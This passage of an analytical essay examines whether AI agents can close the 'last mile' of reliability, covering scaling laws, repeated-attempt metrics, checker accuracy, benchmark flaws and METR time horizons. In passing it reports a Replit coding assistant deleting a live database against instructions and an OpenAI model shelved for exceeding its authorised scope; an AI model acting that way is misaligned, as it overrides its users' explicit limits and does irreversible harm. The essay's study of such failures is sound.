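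These figures make Karpathy's rule look optimistic. At an exponent of 0.5, each nine involves ten times as many faults as the one before, so the work per nine stays constant only if the average fault takes a tenth as much work to fix as before. Automation might achieve that. Waymo uses a separate AI system, called the Critic, to review its cars' driving and pick out undesirable behaviour, and other software to label the recordings, so its engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo has not published the labour it spends per fault, so it is unclear whether such tools keep pace with the growth in faults.

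The law also describes the repair of one design, and a change of design, such as Waymo's move to its fifth-generation system, can break the trend. Progress can also stop. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA trained versions of a simple driving model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings and tested them on two simulated highways with little traffic. The average distance the models drove before leaving the road grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, even though the models kept getting better at predicting human drivers' paths. Neither a larger planning component nor varying the training images helped.

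Naumann and colleagues attribute the stall partly to the training method. The model learned by copying competent drivers, so it had hardly ever seen a car drifting out of its lane and had not learned to steer back. The researchers suggest adding recordings of recoveries. The model is more like Birch than Alder, because more of the same data would not fix the problem but a fairly simple change of method might.

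### What a scaling law implies for the last nines

Most AI systems now improve chiefly through training on more data with more computing power. Researchers describe the gains with scaling laws, in which the error falls as a power of the resource:

E = a × x^(−b),

where x is the amount of data or computing and a is a constant. The arithmetic is the same as Duane's, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times the resource.

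| Exponent b | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Zheng and colleagues found that the average distance between the path their model predicted and the one the human driver took shrank as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. Increasing the data 400-fold, from 10,000 recordings to 4 million, cut that error to about a third. By the same trend, cutting the remaining error to a tenth would take about 210,000 times as much data, or more than 6 billion hours of driving. No company will collect that much, so a tenfold cut would have to come from something other than more recordings of the same type.

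However, prediction error and failure rate may not move together. When Zheng and colleagues let their models drive in a simulator, navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The overall result did not follow a power law.

Some scaling laws also include a floor, a level of error that remains no matter how much data the model gets. Naumann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.4 and a floor just below the error they had already reached. They estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving data, a 3% improvement 29,000 hours and a 5% improvement 273,000. By the same fit, unlimited data would lower the error by only about 7%. They then replaced the part of the model that processes images with a larger version, increasing the whole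 model from 18 million to 32 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger model matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. So the smaller model's curve was a poor guide to how much data the task requires.

The largest study of this type is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict from five seconds of traffic how up to eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. Prediction error fell as training computing increased, following a power law much as it does for language models. For a given amount of computing, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models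 and trained on more data. One explanation the researchers offer is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

They then adapted the models to steer a simulated car through 30-second scenes chosen to be varied and interesting. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve as training compute grew. This is better evidence for the value of scale than a falling prediction error, because each model's decisions affected the situations it faced next. It is also evidence that one general improvement can reduce many kinds of failure without anyone listing them.

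Still, the study doesn't establish how many nines of reliability additional computing would add. A power law plus a floor fitted all of its measures better than a power law alone. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of the floor comes from their limited data and the simplified description of each scene that the models received, but they leave the question open. They also caution that the range of computing they tested, a little over a hundredfold, was too narrow to establish that driving failures follow a power law. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's summary for general readers, makes stronger claims. It states that developers can begin to know "with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance, and it extends a simulation result to real roads.

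Progress can be fast despite steep costs while budgets are growing. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and a developer's total experience, in data or test miles, grows tenfold every year. Each additional nine of reliability takes a hundredfold increase in experience, so the developer gains one every two years for as long as the growth lasts. If the developer instead repeated its latest year's effort every year, the next nine would take about 110 years.

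## Reliability: whether agents succeed every time

The rules about nines treat a system's failure rate as a single number. That number is an average over many tasks, and two systems with the same average can be very different to work with. Suppose an airline tests two agents, Cedar and Hazel, on refund requests, and each decides 90% of them correctly. Cedar fails on all requests for tickets bought through a travel agency, which are a tenth of the total, and on no others. Hazel fails at random and may decide differently if a customer sends the same request again.

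The airline can use Cedar right away by sending agency tickets to its staff and letting Cedar handle the rest unsupervised. With Hazel, someone has to check every decision, because nobody knows in advance which tenth will be wrong. But asking Hazel several times helps, because it usually gets any given request right, whereas Cedar repeats the same wrong answer.

| | Cedar | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
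| Right at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Right in all five attempts | 90% | 59% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 97%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 34.3%.

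Those figures are right for a single task on which each attempt has a 70% chance of success. If 70% is an average over different tasks, the chance of three successes can range from 34.3% to 70%, and the chance of at least one from 70% to 97.3%, depending on whether the agent is more like Hazel or Cedar. Testers therefore can't tell from an average how reliable an agent is, and have to run each task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this and sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. But according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers still report only an average success rate, too often from a single run.

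### Two years of models

The broadest test of agents' reliability comes from the Princeton group that includes Narayanan. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and devised twelve metrics for them. They applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

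| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Little |
| Robustness | Whether success survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Near the maximum for tools and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Clear gains in matching the success rate; mixed results in telling successes from failures |
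| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do | Far fewer violations, mostly of low or moderate severity |

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the right state. The researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

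Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of dates and other data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it finished a task. They also had another language model check the records of the agent's work for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. With every model, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. The agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording a request sometimes hurt their performance.

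An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. For that, the agent must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This is called discrimination. Recent models are much better calibrated than early ones, whose confidence was usually too high. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

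The overall reliability score probably understates the progress. It averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models, so 2/9 of the overall score had little room to rise. Another 2/9 depends on whether an agent takes the same path and uses the same amount of resources each time. That matters for auditing and budgeting but not for correctness, and people also vary the order in which they do a job. Still, outcome consistency, the part that matters most for the last-mile claim, was low for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks.

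Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used only one harness (the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test) for each. Other harnesses could give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made errors. The choice of metrics and their weights is subjective. Where they could, the researchers turned off the random sampling in models' word choice, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. The τ-bench results are coarse, since one task is nearly 4% of the total.

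Anyone who expects the last gaps to close quickly can object that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that gets everything right is also consistent. The researchers agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but think it matters little in practice because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to stay true because people keep designing harder benchmarks. In the meantime, two models with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as Cedar and Hazel do.

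This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but a weaker reason to expect the last gap to take long to close. If test designers keep raising the difficulty, agents will always look unreliable on the newest test, even after they have become dependable on the older ones. The standard for general intelligence is human level, which doesn't rise in this way. The more relevant evidence is that accuracy improved greatly over two years while consistency improved little. The researchers suggest that consistency may be harder to improve, or that developers may not yet have tried to train for it. They suspect that developers did train for calibration and safety, where the gains were large, but they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. If developers haven't yet tried to train for consistency, the gap could close quickly.

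An agent can also become less reliable as it becomes more capable. This happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is only one case, but the model was stronger than any in the Princeton study, and it failed at compliance, one of the areas where the study found the clearest progress. OpenAI soon released a successor, so such a lapse may not take years to fix, though outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the fix was.

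### Buying reliability with more attempts

If an agent fails at random, as Hazel does, its owner can make it more reliable without improving the agent itself. The simplest method is to check each result and run the agent again if the result is wrong. If each attempt fails independently with probability q and the check is perfect, the chance that all k attempts fail is q^k. With three attempts, an agent that fails 10% of the time would fail on one task in 1,000. It needs a second attempt on a tenth of the tasks and a third on a hundredth, so it averages 1.11 runs per task. Apart from the check, adding these two nines of reliability takes 11% more computing and no engineering. If this always worked, Karpathy's rule would be much too pessimistic.

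Voting, in which the owner runs the agent an odd number of times and takes the most common answer, works without a way to check answers. With a 10% failure rate, the majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time with three runs, 0.9% with five and 0.09% with nine. Raising reliability from 90% to 99.9% therefore takes nine times as much computing, compared with 11% more when a check is available. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as the amount of a refund, so it doesn't suit a report or a piece of software. It lowers reliability on tasks that the agent usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers agree, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

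Retrying and voting both depend on failures being independent. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time because it always fails on 3% of tasks and sometimes fails at random on the others. Even with a perfect check for success, retrying can't bring its failure rate below 3%.

| Attempts allowed | Failure rate if all failures are random | Failure rate if 3 of the 10 points always recur |
|---|---|---|
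| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

A second attempt removes most of the failures that retrying can remove, and removing the rest takes better engineering or a new idea. How much retrying helps therefore depends on how many of an agent's failures are random rather than recurring, which varies by task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. It groups the tasks into three types, labelled go, divert and stop. On the divert tasks, the same failures recurred across attempts, and 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times. On the stop tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for succeeding at least once equalled its score for succeeding every time, so retrying would not have helped it there either.

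Using several different models instead of several runs of one helps only if the models fail on different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues caution that language models often share training data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Random failures may also be easier to remove through training. If an agent sometimes solves a task, its developers can reward the successful attempts to make them more common. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between success in one attempt and success in several as a possible reason for this type of training, but says that success in several attempts "neither predicts nor bounds" what training will achieve. The low consistency in the Princeton study is therefore mixed evidence for the last-mile claim, because it means that agents are unreliable but can already do many of the tasks they sometimes fail.

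### Who checks the work

The retry calculation assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a wrong result with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and that the owner keeps running the agent until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

q·a ÷ (q·a + (1 − q)(1 − b)).

If the agent fails 10% of the time and the checker accepts one wrong result in five but never rejects a right one, about 2.2% of the accepted work is wrong. More attempts don't change that share. Going from 90% to 99.9% reliability, a gain of two nines, takes a checker that catches about 99.1% of the errors, which is also two nines. This moves the effort from the agent to the checker, and the owner saves work only where checking is easier than doing the task.

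A poor checker also matters much more when the agent is weak. If the agent is right only 16% of the time, about half of the results the same checker accepts are wrong.

The checker can be a person, a fixed rule, another model or the agent itself. AI coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review what they write. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a monitor built from a language model has the same weaknesses as the agent it watches, and that fixed rules miss failures their writers did not foresee. An agent can check itself to the extent that it is less confident when it is wrong. This ability, called discrimination, hardly improved on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

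Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. The Princeton researchers mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to, and trying again would not undo that. Agents can often make their attempts on a copy, as programmers do, but not when they are dealing with a customer or sending a real bank transfer.

### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

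Programming should be the best case for checking an agent's work, since programmers write automated tests that run in seconds. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), which is then checked with automated tests.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether these projects' maintainers would accept the same patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR scaled the agents'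 results to that figure. For example, it scored an agent at 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The agents scored about 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the work than when tests did. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. An agent that retried until the tests passed would therefore often have stopped at a patch the maintainers would have rejected.

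METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the size of the gap a year later is unknown. The agents seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. That difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only the models that had been the best available at their release.

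The 68% figure also matters to the last-mile claim, because it means maintainers rejected almost a third of the human work that their own projects had already accepted. This puts human programmers at about half a nine by this measure. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards or the artificial setting. But if human level is this low, agents had less distance to cover to reach it than the raw acceptance rates suggest.

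The tests are also flawed. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that on February 23, 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier. OpenAI cited badly designed tests and contamination, which means that models had seen some of the problems in training, inflating their scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

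That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI audited the problems where models did worst, and bad tests are one reason models do badly.

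An agent that solved every problem could still have scored as low as 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers might have spent a long time on the last 16% with nothing to fix. The Princeton researchers saw a similar but smaller effect when they removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks. Accuracy rose for every group of agents, and predictability improved for almost all of them, because the faulty answer key had made rightly confident agents look overconfident. Some of the failures that make the last gap look hard may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

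Other researchers have responded by making the standard stricter. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 open-source maintainers define an acceptable patch for each task in its own benchmark, and spent about 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, and a new benchmark is more useful to its maker if models do badly on it at first.

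### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index also tests whether a customer would accept the result, but for work outside programming. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, video, data analysis and graphic design. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. People compare each result with the work the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the index, reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent.

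By July 2026, the best AI agent's completion rate on freelance jobs was about 16%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that rate to Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the gain came from a better harness that the Center for AI Safety gave the models, according to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

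The index uses human judges because automated ones are not good enough. The Decoder reports that AI judges overrated the agents' work by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. An agent that relied on such a judge to decide when it had finished would deliver a lot of bad work, because its success rate is low and the judge is lenient.

Karpathy's march of nines begins once a system works about 90% of the time, so it doesn't describe most of the shortfall on these projects, where the success rate is 16%. Either the agents lack abilities that the work requires, or they lose their way during a job that takes a professional a day or more. That counts against the premise that AI systems can already demonstrate most of what general intelligence requires, at least for work of this length and kind. The index sets a strict standard, because the agent has to match a particular professional's finished work, which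 another freelancer might not always do either. But it also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with the client, which makes it easier. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over a freelancer's whole job.

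## Long tasks: whether agents stay on course

Half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and agents do much better on work that takes minutes. Agents may lose track of a long job, or a long job may be more likely to contain something they can't do. METR has collected the most data on the subject, and researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from it.

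### Measuring tasks by human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, over more than 800 attempts at the tasks, and used researchers' estimates of the time for the other 21. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times.

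The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

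The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter, so an agent that managed hour-long tasks half the time could manage only 10- to 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95% with any confidence.

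How long a task takes a person depends on who does it. When METR tested agents on changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A 16-hour horizon measured against newcomers could therefore be one to three hours against people who know the project.

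The professionals also failed often. On the two groups of longer tasks, 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded, or 51%. In some of the failed attempts, they may have given up on tasks they could have finished. Still, human reliability on these tasks, under these conditions, is well below 90%, so an agent doesn't need 99% to match it.

### Horizons in late 2026

Agents soon became too capable for the test to measure well. In January 2026, METR announced Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger set as nearly saturated. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, the upper limit of what the test can measure, and METR cautioned that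 results at that level were noisy.

METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours because a horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, and estimating it requires both shorter and longer tasks. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, few harder ones remain, and one or two lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. The interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, already ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

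METR published its next update on November 20. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The earlier plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 paper.

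The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one professional typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the professionals' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

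Equal multiples on the chart may also not be equally hard for AI to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI systems instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

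### A half-life for agents

It is not obvious why an agent that can do eight hours of work can't do sixteen by doing eight twice. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the work would take a human, however far it has got. The chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has a 50% chance of completing eight hours of work, it has a 25% chance of completing sixteen.

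The same assumption gives the horizon at any other success rate. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving for time t is e^(−λt). The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length T_p, so e^(−λT_p) = p and T_p = −ln p ÷ λ. Dividing this by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

T_p = T_50 × ln p ÷ ln 0.5.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 960 minutes × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes. The 99.9% horizon is about 1.4 minutes. When the success rate p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

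A tenfold increase in an agent's time horizon takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) and adds a nine of reliability on tasks of a fixed length. The agent therefore gains a nine about every 23 months if its horizon doubles every seven months, or about every 13 months if it doubles every four. This resembles Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, but it concerns calendar time, and each nine could cost more than the last if budgets are growing.

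In Ord's explanation of the constant hazard, a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes the 100 steps 90% of the time. In Ord's model, an agent that learned to do this would have horizons ten times as long at every success rate, a gain that would otherwise take 3.3 doublings. Ord took the good fit of his model as a sign that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

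People seemed to do better. In METR's data, the professionals succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but the correct figure is about 0.4%. Success squares each time the task length doubles, so it falls to 25% at 3 hours, about 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. People therefore exceeded the half-life model's prediction by more than he stated. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern could arise from pooling people of different ability, even if each had a constant hazard.

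### How much the curve matters

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts that a model's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when he wrote, it was about four times, which he considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, consistently higher than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR had few long tasks at the time, so part of that difference may be noise.

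METR's own curve allows for larger ratios. Solving it for the horizon at success rate p gives

T_p = T_50 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

With a slope β of 0.8, the 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues measured. The 99% horizon is then about 312 times shorter (99^1.25), compared with only 69 times shorter under the half-life model.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon on METR's curve with slope 0.8 |
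|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 10 seconds |

The two curves are close at the success rates METR can measure but differ widely at the rates it can't. On the second curve, each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about 18 instead of 10. Regaining the lost length takes 4.2 doublings, which is 29 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 17 months if it doubles every four.

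METR's curve predicts more success on long tasks than a constant hazard does. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour task, about a month's work, 14% of the time on METR's curve and 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test which formula fits better, so it is unclear whether such an agent would be unreliable at a month's work or almost certain to fail.

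Very high success rates are also hard to check. By the rule of three, confirming a 99% rate takes about 300 successes in a row, and a few faulty tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, would hide it. If tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found, an agent that falls just short of 99% on one probably also falls just short on the other, so a slight improvement could move its 99% horizon from under 2 minutes to over 30.

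### The dispute over whether hazard falls during a task

When an agent's success declines more slowly with task length than a half-life model predicts, this suggests that its hazard rate falls during a task. An agent that has survived the first hour may have understood the problem, making it less likely to fail in the second. In a January 2026 blog post, Fergus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard rate, and a lower value means a falling one. He found a shape near 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The following month, Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

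Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that neither conclusion follows from the curves, because a horizon curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks in a test and 16 hours on the other half. It completes about 35% of the 8-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. A single half-life fitted to that result would predict about 13% at 16 hours, but the agent completes 25%. Its hazard appears to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

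Zhao went further and proved that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazard rises. No amount of data on single runs can distinguish these cases, so the curves can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task also help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success, and if it falls, they are less likely. Differences between tasks cancel out because both runs are of the same task.

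Zhao applied this test to METR's published records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising hazard. This evidence was weaker in the newer data. It appeared for three of the five models that allowed the best version of the test, but for none of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

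These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, since shared faults in the testing equipment would make the hazard appear to rise. Any link between a task's difficulty and how often METR ran it must not vary with task length. Most importantly, a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder from the start, they would produce the same numbers even if the hazard didn't rise during a task. Zhao acknowledges these limits and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing, which Zhao then checked. The negative result about the curves rests on well-known results in survival analysis and is much firmer than the finding of a rising hazard.

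### Agents at work inside AI companies

METR scores its tasks automatically and agents work on them without help, whereas OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* covers tasks that its own researchers give its agents. Success rates on these tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated the human times, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. An intervention may have rescued a failing agent, or the researcher may only have changed the request. An agent that needs some guidance during a day's work is also not obviously worse than a new colleague.

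OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, counted only tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Human time the task would take | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress on real work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The table also fits poorly with a single half-life. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. In March, the prediction would have been 5% and the actual figure was 13%. Either length matters less than the half-life model implies,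 or researchers delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to handle them.

In the October figures, the 50% horizon on this work is roughly two hours, compared with 16 or more for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that agents manage tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He gives METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview as about 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one.

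Much of that gap may come from how human time is measured. If the companies' estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, METR's finding that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long could account for all of the gap at OpenAI, but not all of it at Google. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, and METR's data support him. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and changing conditions, and agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But agents improved at the same rate on messier tasks as on the others, with no plateau.

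### Losing the thread or meeting one hard step

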